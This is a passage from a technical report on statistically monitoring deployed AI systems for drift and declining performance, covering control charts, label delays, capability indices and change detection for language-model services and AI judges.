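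They also trained a network to tell vehicles from animals in small photographs. Its raw confidence scores were far from calibrated. According to the formula they fitted, a score of 99 percent meant only about a 66 percent chance that the photograph showed a vehicle. They corrected the scores before monitoring began.

In the main test, the researchers left airplanes and birds out of both training and correction. The chart raised no alarm during 8,000 images of other subjects, then raised one after 47 images of airplanes and birds. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000 per image, so even one false alarm in 8,000 images was unlikely. The test was also easier than real use, because the new subjects arrived all at once. If only one image in 20 showed an airplane or a bird, it would take 940 images to include 47 of them, and the ordinary images in between would pull the chart's running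 sum back toward zero.

A chart can also miss a change if it is tuned for the wrong direction. In the same test, charts tuned to δ = 2 or γ = 0.5 detected the new subjects, but charts tuned to δ = 0.5 or γ = 2 did not. A team that doesn't know how calibration might fail needs several charts and must allow for the extra false alarms they cause.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. Suppose fog lowers a program's confidence in its answers from 95 to 70 percent, and 70 percent of them are right. The predictions are still calibrated, so the chart raises no alarm, even though the error rate has risen from 5 to 30 percent.

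### Late, missing and selective labels

All these charts need correct answers, which may arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and that a borrower may default months after a lending decision. For the Veterans score, nobody can know the full outcome until 90 days have passed.

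Labels that arrive at different speeds can also bias a chart. A customer may report a fraud within days, but the bank can count a payment as honest only after the time for complaints has passed. If the bank plots labels as they arrive, fraud will seem more common among recent payments than it is. The bank can avoid this by waiting the same length of time before plotting each payment. Leest and colleagues faced a similar problem with a dataset of finished loans, which included the newest loans only if they had ended early, so they left out the later part of the data to limit the bias.

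When an event is rare, labeled cases of it accumulate slowly, even if each label arrives promptly. Prathapan and colleagues charted specificity partly because their data contained few cancers. Suppose a clinic screens 100 women a day and five in every 1,000 have cancer. The clinic then sees one cancer every two days. If the program's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, each cancer provides 0.044 units of evidence. With the alarm set to allow one false alarm every two years, the delay formula gives a delay of about 133 cancers, or nearly nine months.

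Sometimes the model's output determines which cases get labels. Suppose a program flags 100 of 1,000 patients, doctors examine only those 100, and 60 turn out to have the disease. The hospital knows that precision is 60 percent but doesn't know how many cases the program missed. It could examine a random tenth of the other 900 patients. If that sample contains 4 cases, the program missed an estimated 40, which gives a sensitivity of 60 percent. The estimate is rough, since 2 cases would give 75 percent and 6 would give 50.

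A random sample must also change when the mix of inputs changes. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that is its usual mix. Suppose a program gives false alerts for 8 percent of men and 20 percent of women, so the monthly check shows a false alert rate of 9.2 percent. If the hospital's patients become 90 percent women, the true rate rises to 18.8 percent, but the check still shows 9.2 percent. An input monitor contributes to safety here, even though the hospital has timely labels, because it shows that the sample no longer represents the patients.

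Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The most common method of monitoring AI was to compare its past results with radiologists' reports by hand. Statistical monitoring was much rarer. Lack of staff time and money was one of the main obstacles.

### Predictions that change outcomes

Acting on a prediction may prevent the predicted event. Suppose a program gives each of 100 hospital patients a 40 percent chance of deteriorating, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 20 patients deteriorate instead of 40. A risk-adjusted CUSUM tuned to a halving of the odds, with a limit of 4, would signal after about 47 patients that the program overestimates risk, even though its predictions are correct for untreated patients.

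Retraining on these outcomes would make things worse. The new model would predict a 20 percent risk for such patients, and if doctors then stopped treating them, the risk would return to 40 percent. Conversely, if a staff shortage prevents treatment, twice as many patients deteriorate, but the chart looks normal because outcomes match the original predictions again.

A hospital can record who received treatment and adjust the expected risk for it, but doctors tend to treat the patients who worry them most, so the adjustment may be wrong. Running the program for a time without showing staff its predictions gives cleaner data. This is easiest before launch, because withholding warnings from staff who already rely on them could harm patients.

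Predictions can influence the labels as well as the outcomes. If a radiologist sees the AI's answer before writing the report, and the hospital then uses the report as the correct answer, measured accuracy may rise only because the radiologist has started to defer to the AI.

### Estimating harm without labels

When labels are unavailable, a second model can be trained to estimate the deployed model's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that uses these estimates in a sequential test in place of the true errors. The test is meant to raise an alarm only when a shift degrades performance.

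In the earlier example, an estimator could learn from labelled data that the X-ray program makes errors on 5 percent of adults' images and 20 percent of children's. If half the new images came from children, it would estimate an overall error rate of 12.5 percent without needing new labels. This works only if the relation between inputs and errors stays the same and the labelled data include enough children. If a new disease doubled the error rate on adult images that looked familiar, the estimate would not change. Label-free monitors like this can therefore help separate harmful from harmless input drift, but they cannot rule out concept drift.

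*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that some methods assume error is higher on new data than on the training data, which causes frequent false alarms when a shift is harmless.

Leest and colleagues show that an estimate can fail badly when its assumption is wrong. They studied a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will not renew. In one scenario, users became less active. In another, a database fault recorded zero activity for half of them. Both changes lowered recorded activity, but only the first made users more likely to leave.

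The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score in two ways. Importance weighting gives more weight to old, labelled users who resemble the new ones. It assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport matches each new user to an old one and copies the old user's label. This assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

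| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held. When both changes happened together, each was less accurate than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on old, labelled data and then running the model on the result, which generally improved the estimates in their experiments. But a team can do this only if its software records which step failed, for example by marking each row where a database lookup found no match. The method also assumes that similar users behave as they did before.

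### The FAMOS study

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried several label-free monitors together at two sites in Britain's National Health Service. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The team ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. Images stayed at each site, and only summary results went to a central dashboard.

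To monitor inputs, the platform turned each image into an embedding, reduced it to 27 numbers and computed Hotelling's T². It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site. The paper reports that 90 percent of the flagged images had real quality problems, though its breakdown covers 66 of the 78, or 85 percent. The most common problem was a badly positioned patient, followed by implants or other medical devices.

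The number of flags is weak evidence of drift because the researchers set the limit using the same images. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from them, found the 90th percentile of T² in each, and used the 95th percentile of those values as the limit. A limit set this way will flag slightly under 10 percent of the images whatever their quality, and this one flagged 78 of 898, or 8.7 percent. The quality problems in the flagged images are better evidence that the monitor picks out useful cases, but the paper does not report how common such problems were among the images that passed.

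The researchers monitored the tool's outputs with risk-adjusted CUSUM charts, but defined the variables differently. They set y to 1 when the tool reported a finding, whether or not the finding was correct, and p was the expected chance of that report given the patient's age and sex. One chart was designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a report, and another to detect a halving. The researchers used 5,000 simulated runs to set each chart's limit so that it had about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

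Four charts raised alarms. One tool reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two findings concerning the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the mediastinum more often. Luis and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charts and acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. If each chart had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 80 charts, such as two for each of 40 findings, would produce four false alarms on average.

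These results cover only the first site because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days and the researchers tried to retrieve the second site's data too late. The study also had no known change for the monitors to detect and didn't check the tools' accuracy. It shows that hospitals can run such monitors on commercial tools whose inner workings they cannot see, with results on the dashboard after about 20 seconds, but not how reliably the monitors detect drift or whether an alarm means worse performance.

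At both sites, four readers also accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement did not change at the first site. At the second, the fitted agreement rate rose from about 70 to 83 percent, though no individual reader's rate crossed the limits of a CUSUM chart. The readers may have grown too trusting or learned when the tools were right. The study had no correct answers to compare against, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

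### What to do after an alarm

Kore and colleagues suggest labelling data when an input alarm goes off, so that a hospital runs a full evaluation only when its inputs have changed. It makes sense to check first for a broken data feed or a changed scanner setting, which is quicker. Leest and colleagues add that the size of a data fault doesn't show how much it affects performance. Losing a whole group of features may have little effect on performance, while a short delay in updating one feature may reduce it seriously. Their method estimates how much performance each repair would restore, so engineers can start with the repair that would restore the most.

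If the data are sound, the team needs labels for a random sample of recent cases. About 250 cases give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10 to 15 percent, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly concluding that it has risen. If children make up only 4 percent of the images, such a sample would include about ten of them, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. The team should sample any new or unusual group separately, then weight the results by each group's share of the inputs to estimate the overall error rate. If labels will take weeks, the team may need to warn users or switch to a fallback in the meantime.

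After an alarm on a performance chart, the team should examine the errors that caused it. When the chart tracks surgical deaths, Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent expert review the deaths that led to the alarm. The risk model may have left out something important about the patients, or the problem may be in the care before or after the operation. An alarm for improved performance also needs a response, because if the expected error rate is now too high, the chart will be slow to detect a later decline until someone re-estimates that rate.

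The right response depends on what the investigation finds.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A data fault | Repair it and check that the chart returns to normal |
| New inputs, with acceptable performance | Add them to the evaluated envelope and the reference sample |
| Poor performance on an identifiable group | Stop using the system for that group |
| Wrong probabilities, with cases still ranked correctly | Recalibrate |
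| A lasting change in the relation between inputs and answers | Retrain and evaluate again |

Restricting use is often the fastest way to limit harm. A hospital that finds its adult X-ray program unreliable on young children can send their images straight to a radiologist and keep using the program for adults. This requires a dependable way to identify the children, such as their recorded age.

Recalibration takes little effort, but Franck and colleagues advise against doing it automatically after each alarm because it can hide the cause. In their photograph test, it would have adjusted the probabilities without improving the network's ability to recognize airplanes. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. They also warn that recalibration may not suit the Veterans score. It usually leaves the order of patients unchanged,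 so the same tenth of veterans would count as high-risk and precision would stay at 14 percent. A cut-off based on recalibrated probabilities would instead flag fewer veterans when the outcome becomes rarer.

A retrained model needs its own evaluation and new chart limits. The evaluation should include the original kinds of input, because training on recent cases can improve performance on them while reducing it on others.

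## Capability indices and what they can say about an AI system

After measuring an AI system's performance, a team has to decide whether that performance is good enough. Factories often make similar decisions about their processes using a capability index, which compares how much variation the specification limits allow with how much the process varies. A 2026 proposal adapts the index to AI systems, but the adapted version measures something different.

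### Cp, Cpk and Ppk

Let USL and LSL be the upper and lower specification limits, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of individual measurements. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* defines the two most common indices as

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = min[ (USL − μ) / 3σ, (μ − LSL) / 3σ ]

Cp is the width of the specification divided by six standard deviations, a range that covers 99.73 percent of a normal distribution when centred on its mean. It does not depend on where the process is centred. Cpk uses the distance from the mean to the nearer limit, so it equals Cp for a centred process and is lower otherwise. Many manufacturers require a Cpk of at least 1.33, which puts the nearer limit four standard deviations from the mean.

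The blood-pressure model from the first section had limits of ±5 mmHg. With an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 1 mmHg, its Cp and Cpk are both 1.67. If the average error moves to 2 mmHg, Cp stays at 1.67 but Cpk falls to 1. The weaker model, with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, has a Cpk of 0.42.

Ppk has the same formula as Cpk but a different estimate of σ. Cpk conventionally uses the variation within small groups of measurements taken close together, while Ppk uses the standard deviation of all the measurements. *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, by Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, gives an example with 25 groups of four machined shafts and limits of ±25 microns. The standard deviation was 4.74 microns within groups but 6.11 overall, because the group averages also varied. Cpk was therefore 1.71 and Ppk 1.32, so the shafts met a requirement of 1.33 on Cpk but not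 on Ppk. Steiner, Abraham and MacKay prefer Ppk because customers receive all the variation. Similarly, if an AI system's performance varies from day to day or from hospital to hospital, an index based only on the variation within each day or hospital would make the system look too good.

### Stable and capable processes

A capability index describes a process during the period the data cover. It predicts future output only if the process is stable, so ASTM tells users to evaluate the state of control before capability. A stable process can still fail to meet its specification, as the weaker blood-pressure model does.

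Wheeler, in *The Four Possibilities for Any Process*, names the four combinations. The table illustrates them with the blood-pressure model.

| | Meets the specification | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "Ideal state": errors stay centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg | "Threshold state": errors stay centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg |
| Unstable | "Brink of chaos": the average error keeps moving, but predictions have so far stayed within 5 mmHg | "State of chaos": the average error keeps moving, and many predictions miss by more than 5 mmHg |

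In the threshold state, looking for a special cause wastes time because there isn't one. Wheeler recommends correcting the average, changing the process fundamentally or, as a last resort, changing the specification with the customer's approval. He warns that in the state he calls the brink of chaos, managers neglect the process because its output looks fine, and failures can then begin without warning.

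Steiner and colleagues are less strict about instability. As a cutting tool wears down, the size of the parts it makes keeps changing, but every part can still meet the specification if workers replace the tool in time. A model that loses accuracy at a known rate and is retrained on schedule is similar. But if inspectors measure only the first five parts from each new tool, the chart looks stable and the index is high, even if the last parts from each tool are out of specification. A team that tested its model only in the week after each retraining would make the same mistake.

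### Specification limits for an AI system

For an AI system's outputs, a team can require a minimum recall (the share of real cases the system finds), a maximum error rate or a maximum response time. Choosing these limits is a value judgement. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but leaves open how to choose the threshold. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares the choice to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which came from decades of expert deliberation and public commitment.

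Inputs to an AI system rarely have natural specification limits. The hole a shaft must fit sets its maximum thickness, but no brightness level by itself makes an X-ray unacceptable, because whether the program reads the image correctly also depends on the program and the rest of the image. A team could take limits from a declared list of operating conditions, such as the 2.2 to 3.8 degree descent path for the runway program. An index of descent angles would then measure how reliably aircraft stay on that path, but not how well the program finds runways.

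### The proposal by Albertini and colleagues

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a capability index for a system's measured performance. Their method has four steps:

1. Agree on a specification limit with the people who depend on the system.
2. Draw a random test sample from each important group of cases, in proportion to the group's share of real use.
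3. Resample the test results 1,000 times with the bootstrap, and compute a 95 percent confidence interval for the performance measure.
4. Compute the index.

For a minimum requirement, the index is

(mean − LSL) / (mean − lower end of the confidence interval)

When a requirement sets a maximum, the formula uses the upper limit and the upper end of the interval. If a measure has both a lower and an upper limit, the index is the smaller of the two results. Albertini and colleagues call values below 1 unacceptable, a value of 1 the minimum, and values above 2 excellent.

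They applied the method to two commercial systems. The first estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs. An estimate counted as correct if it fell within a range that an expert had worked out by hand, and the company required at least 70 percent of estimates to be correct. The system got 35 of 42 right, or 83 percent. It failed on images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck. The confidence interval ran from 71.4 to 92.9 percent, and the bootstrap mean was 83.4 percent, so the index was

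(0.834 − 0.700) / (0.834 − 0.714) = 1.12

The paper prints this fraction upside down in one place, but its definition gives 1.12. Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider deploying the system as long as it continued monitoring.

The second system detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98 percent of frauds. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, a recall of 99.1 percent. With a confidence interval from 98.55 to 99.67 percent, the index was 1.98. The system also flagged 10,365 legitimate transactions, so more than half of its alerts were wrong. Because the index covers only recall, it doesn't show whether the company should accept that many false alerts.

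The researchers then interviewed four AI specialists. All four strongly agreed that the method was useful and that they would adopt it. Three strongly agreed that the index suits deployment decisions. The fourth partly agreed, but asked what the index adds when performance is far above or below the requirement. Another specialist noted that the index is valid only if a single measure captures everything the business cares about. Two of the four had led the projects being tested, and the researchers presented the method before asking for opinions. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how other engineers would receive the method, and they don't test whether the index leads to better decisions.

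### What the adapted index measures

The original Cpk divides by the spread of individual results, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. The adapted index divides by half the width of a confidence interval, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an equally good system can score higher just because it was tested on more images. If the cargo system had got the same 83 percent right on 168 images instead of 42, its index would have been about 2.2, or "excellent". With 10 correct out of 12, it would have scored about 0.5, or "unacceptable".

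The interval reported for fraud recall is hard to reconcile with the reported sample size. For 9,033 frauds and a recall of 99.1 percent, the usual binomial formula gives a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 0.2 percentage points, which would make the index about 5.6. The reported interval is plus or minus 0.56 points, which fits a sample of about 1,100 frauds. Albertini and colleagues write that they resample the full test set, but they may have used a smaller sample without reporting it, and outsiders cannot check because the data are private.

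The adapted index is above 1 exactly when the lower end of the confidence interval is above the requirement. It therefore measures confidence that average performance meets the requirement on cases like those in the test sample, not how much performance varies between days, sites or groups of users.

That confidence also depends on how the team computes the interval. The bootstrap interval is too narrow here because the sample is small. A cargo system with a true success rate of exactly 70 percent would get at least 35 of 42 images right 3.8 percent of the time, more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval should allow at each end. The exact binomial interval for 35 out of 42 starts at 68.6 percent, below the requirement, and using it would lower the index from 1.12 to about 0.9. Steiner and colleagues recommend at least 100 observations for a capability study.

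### Systems close to the threshold

Factories often approve a process if its estimated Cpk reaches a fixed threshold, such as 1.33. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, show that a process whose true Cpk equals the threshold passes about half the time, however large the sample. For normally distributed data, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

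SE = √[ (1/9 + Cpk²/2) / n ]

With a Cpk of 1.33 and 32 measurements, the standard error of the estimate is 0.18. If the true Cpk is within 0.05 of the threshold, the decision about whether it meets the threshold is wrong more than 30 percent of the time. Jiang and Yang also resampled data on 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. Most decisions were stable, but for about 8 percent of the dimensions, more than one in five resamples reversed the decision.

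The same is true of success rates. If the cargo company had required a system to get at least 70 percent of the 42 test images right, a system with a true success rate of 70 percent would have passed half the time, and one with a true rate of 65 percent about a quarter of the time.

In *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), Jiang and Yang add a safety margin. A process passes only if

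estimated Cpk ≥ threshold + k · SE

The value of k depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad process than to reject a good one. If a wrong approval is r times as bad as a wrong rejection, a process can be approved when the probability that it is below the threshold is at most 1/(1 + r), and k is the corresponding quantile of the normal distribution.

| Cost of wrong approval ÷ cost of wrong rejection | Tolerated probability | k |
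|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.64 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 |

For a cost ratio of 19 and 32 measurements, the estimated Cpk has to reach about 1.69 to show that the true value is above 1.33. At a ratio of 20, 331 of the 880 dimensions passed the rule, compared with 396 under the simple threshold. A good process near the threshold will often fail, but with more measurements the estimate doesn't have to exceed 1.33 by as much.

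Jiang and Yang also report that the margin cut expected losses by 93 percent at a cost ratio of 20. That figure is for a simulated process exactly at the threshold, and they appear to count every approval of it as a mistake, although they define such a process as capable. The benefit would be smaller across a realistic mix of processes. In the factory data, the estimated saving at the same ratio was 65 percent for normally distributed dimensions and 78 percent for the others.

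Albertini and colleagues' index already includes a margin of this kind. Requiring an index of at least 1 is roughly the same as setting k to 1.96, which suits a case where a wrong deployment is 39 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Requiring an index of 2 sets k to 3.92, which implies that a wrong deployment is more than 20,000 times as bad. Few teams would choose that ratio deliberately, so it makes more sense to choose k based on how bad each error is than to aim for an "excellent" index.

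### Pass/fail results and heavy tails

The standard Cpk doesn't work for individual pass/fail results because the requirement applies to the success rate, while the standard deviation describes the scores of single images. Each image scores either 1 or 0, so at a success rate of 83 percent the scores have a standard deviation of 0.37, and the cargo system's Cpk would be 0.12. Reaching 1.33 would take a success rate above 99 percent, although the company asked for only 70 percent.

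A team could compute the index from daily success rates instead, but the result would depend on the number of images per day. If results were independent and the success rate stayed at 83 percent, the index would be about 1.2 for 100 images a day and 2.4 for 400.

When measurements have heavy or skewed tails, Cpk can also make limit violations seem rarer than they are. Suppose a system's response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 second, and the upper limit is 4 seconds. The standard deviation is 1 second as well, so Cpk is 1. For normally distributed data, a Cpk of 1 would mean about 0.13 percent of responses were too slow. The actual share is 1.8 percent, nearly 14 times as high.

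*Practical Process Capability Indices Workflows* (2026), also by Jiang and Yang, recommends replacing the mean with the median and three standard deviations with the distance from the median to an extreme percentile:

(USL − median) / (99.865th percentile − median)

For the response times, this gives 0.56, which correctly shows that the system misses its requirement. But estimating such an extreme percentile takes a large sample or an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the requirement is that no more than 1 percent of responses take longer than 4 seconds, counting the slow ones is simpler.

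### A lower bound for each subgroup

For pass/fail results, a team can compute a lower confidence bound on the success rate instead of an index. The system passes if the bound is above the requirement. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) used such a test to decide whether AI agents could handle some cases without human review. It used samples of 60 to 150 cases and a target fixed in advance.

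*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how to calculate a system's chance of passing a test before collecting any data. Suppose the test requires a 90 percent success rate, shown with 95 percent confidence. The smallest sample that can meet this requirement is 29 cases, and the system must get all of them right. A system with a true success rate of 95 percent would do so only 23 percent of the time, but with about 200 cases it would pass about 80 percent of the time.

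A single test of all cases together can hide a subgroup that the system serves badly. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives an example in which the highest acceptable failure rate is 5 percent. The system fails on 15 percent of cases in a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of the population, and on 2 percent of all other cases. An audit of 400 random cases would approve the system 85 percent of the time, and an audit of 1,600 would almost always approve it. Larger audits are more likely to approve the system despite the subgroup's failures because the overall failure rate is below the limit.

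Testing the subgroup reliably would take 312 cases from it, and a random sample would need about 31,200 cases to include that many. A team that can identify the subgroup's members in advance needs to sample only those 312. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) reports that the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends analysing AI devices by subgroups such as sex, age, race, clinical site and imaging equipment.

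If every subgroup must pass, a system that is good enough in all of them can still fail. With ten subgroups and an independent 80 percent chance of passing each test, it will pass all ten only about 11 percent of the time. The team can collect more data, or approve the system only for the subgroups that passed and keep testing the rest.

### What an index adds to a control chart

A capability index measures how much room a process has before it fails its requirement. This helps a team decide how sensitive its control chart should be. For the blood-pressure model with a Cpk of 1.67, the average error can move by 2 mmHg before Cpk falls to 1, so a less sensitive chart is enough. If Cpk is already close to the minimum, even a small change is worth investigating.

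An index cannot detect drift by itself because it ignores the order of the data. Ppk for the 100 shaft measurements would be 1.32 whether the large values were scattered through the production run or all came at the end. Albertini and colleagues' index can even rise while performance falls, if a team keeps adding new results to the old ones. Suppose the cargo system is tested on 42 images a month, and its success rate falls by one percentage point each month, from 83 percent in the first to 72 percent in the twelfth. The average over the year is 78 percent, but the index rises from about 1.2 to 2.2 because the sample has grown to 504 images. The system is then rated "excellent" three months before its success rate would drop below 70 percent if the decline continued.

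Computing the index separately for each month would remove this effect. Steiner and colleagues recommend plotting past values of Ppk over time and reporting the latest one with a control chart and a histogram. But a success rate based on 42 images has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a monthly index would be too noisy to quickly show a decline of one point a month. A CUSUM chart of the individual results would detect the decline sooner.

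## Language models and agents

The systems in earlier sections mostly take one kind of input and use a model that stays the same between evaluations. Chatbots accept almost any text, as do AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Developers may also change the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on while the users and their requests stay the same. A monitor therefore has to distinguish changes in the users from changes in the system.

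### Why the tested conditions are harder to state

Nobody can write limits for free text the way engineers wrote limits for an aircraft's descent angle. A test set of single questions is also weak evidence of how a model will behave at the thirtieth turn of a conversation, where the prompt includes all the earlier turns. Tools add web pages, files and search results that no evaluator has seen.

The system itself can change without users noticing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a provider may change a model that customers reach over the internet: training it further, storing its parameters less precisely to save money, replacing it with a smaller imitation, or editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text.

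Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding agent worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic first lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning. Then a bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and led to odd tool choices. Finally, a new instruction to keep answers short hurt the quality of its code.

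A chart of users' prompts would probably not have revealed any of these changes, because users caused none of them. Tests of the underlying model would have missed them too, since Anthropic's direct service for developers was unaffected. Even tests of the whole product would have missed the bug if every test began a new conversation, so a test set for an agent has to include long and interrupted sessions.

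Sometimes the test set doesn't match real use from the start. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Microsoft, where privacy rules prevent developers from reading users' prompts. A language model inside the protected system gives each request labels such as purpose, subject and tone. Software adds others, such as length, for a total of 21. Only these labels leave the system.

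For each descriptor, the monitor measures the distance between its distribution in real use and in the test set. It then compares this distance with the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the categories:

alignment = 1 − distance / average shuffled distance

Negative values count as zero. Identical distributions score 1, and a test set that matches real use no better than chance scores 0. For requests to create Excel files, Microsoft's old hand-made test set scored 0.284 against a week of real use in April 2026. The researchers had a language model write new test prompts to match the real mix of descriptors, which raised the score to 0.917. An AI judge rated the product's accuracy at 3.71 out of 5 on the new prompts, compared with 4.29 on the old ones.

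Levit and colleagues conclude that the old test set inflated the product's scores. That is plausible, but the new prompts are synthetic and may be harder than real ones for reasons that the descriptors don't capture. The alignment score averages the descriptors, so it barely reflects unusual combinations of them. Prompts whose descriptors the researchers drew independently of one another still scored 0.897.

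The monitor labels a score below one third "bad" and a score of at least two thirds "good". These cut-offs divide the scale into three equal parts, so they are not control limits and do not correspond to any particular false-alarm rate.

### What a team can chart

A signal is most useful when few things can change it. In the table, "the system" means the model, its instructions, its documents and its tools.

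| Signal | What can move it |
|---|---|
| Embeddings or descriptors of users' prompts | Users |
| Refusal rate | Users or the system |
| Format errors, such as a missing field in an answer that other software has to read | Users or the system |
| Tool-call mix, the share of calls that go to each tool | Users or the system |
| An AI judge's scores for live answers | Users, the system or the judge |
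| Fixed test prompts, rerun regularly and checked by a rule | The system |
| Fixed answers with human scores, regraded by the AI judge | The judge |

The first row assumes that the model computing the embeddings or descriptors stays the same. If Microsoft updated the model that labels prompts, its monitor could report a change in users that never happened. Relabelling a fixed set of prompts from time to time would reveal this.

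Combining signals narrows down the cause of a change. Suppose an assistant's refusal rate with users rises from 2 to 5 percent. If its refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts has also risen, the system has changed, and rerunning those prompts with a saved copy of the documents the assistant previously drew on shows whether new documents are responsible. If the rate on the fixed prompts is steady, users are probably asking for different things, although those prompts may not cover the affected topic.

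*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how a company might organize such tests for models it buys. The company defines unacceptable failures for each use, groups its test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times, and records the versions of the model and instructions. If the results in any group fail to meet a set threshold, the company changes the prompt, switches to a fallback or tests the system again. These thresholds are specification limits because they are based on the company's needs, so a control chart of the same results can still give an earlier warning.

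Even one very short prompt can reveal that a model has changed. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 live services from ten providers and requested a single token in reply. For each token i, they averaged the log probability over 24 requests and compared it with the average over the previous 24:

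S = average over i of |new average − old average|

The researchers reported a change when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average. Over a combined 43 years of observation, they found 37 suspected changes, but nobody confirmed any of them. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply. Without confirmed changes, the researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate. But even if all 37 were false alarms, each service would have had only about one every 14 months.

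In tests on altered copies of five models, the method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones slightly better than a set of 100 algebra questions did. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. However, only 23 percent of the services they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities the method requires.

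An alarm from this method doesn't show whether the model has become worse. One of the suspected changes, for example, probably affected only how the service converts tokens into text. The method also compares each day with the day before, so a team that wants to test whether a model is still the one it evaluated should keep the probabilities from the time of the evaluation as a fixed reference.

### Randomness between runs

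A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, even when nothing has changed. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens. But answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a service processes many users' requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch and the hardware slightly alter the calculations.

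*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured how much answers to the same prompt vary by running each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models. At a temperature of zero, the ratio of different answers to runs was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, or about seven and three different answers in 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was different. The study counted any difference in wording, so it doesn't show how often the meaning changed, and both models are now old.

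This variation is common-cause variation, and control limits have to allow for it. Suppose a team runs 100 fixed prompts a day. The system always passes 80 of them and passes each of the other 20 half the time, for an average pass rate of 90 percent. Only the 20 uncertain prompts vary from day to day, so the daily rate has a standard deviation of

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 = 2.2 percentage points

The usual binomial formula for a 90 percent pass rate gives 3 points because it treats each day's prompts as a new random sample, so limits based on it would be about a third too wide. Running each prompt five times would reduce the true figure to 1 point. The simplest way to get the right limits is to run the whole set on many days before monitoring starts, so that the reference sample also includes the effects of busy servers and different hardware.

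*Recursive Governance* (2026) shows that a monitor's accuracy can depend on how its threshold is set. In a simulation with ten healthy agents and seven altered ones, a threshold based on 1,000 bootstrap samples correctly separated the two groups. A threshold based on splitting the data in half would have flagged three of the healthy agents.

### When the judge changes

Many companies use a second language model, called a judge, to grade their product's answers. If the average grade falls, the product may have become worse, or the judge's provider may have updated the judge. *Who Drifted*, a June 2026 study by Yitao Li, tests a way to tell these two causes apart.

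The method uses anchor items, which are old answers that people have already scored. The current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals. Neither the answers nor the human scores ever change, so if the judge starts to disagree with the human scores more, or in a different direction, the judge must have changed. With all scores between 0 and 1, the monitor tracks

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

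When g is 0.5, they agree. If the judge becomes more lenient by 0.06, g rises by 0.03. An e-process, the running measure of evidence described in the section on sequential tests, tests whether g has moved from its original average. A separate e-process tests whether grades on the product's live answers are falling.

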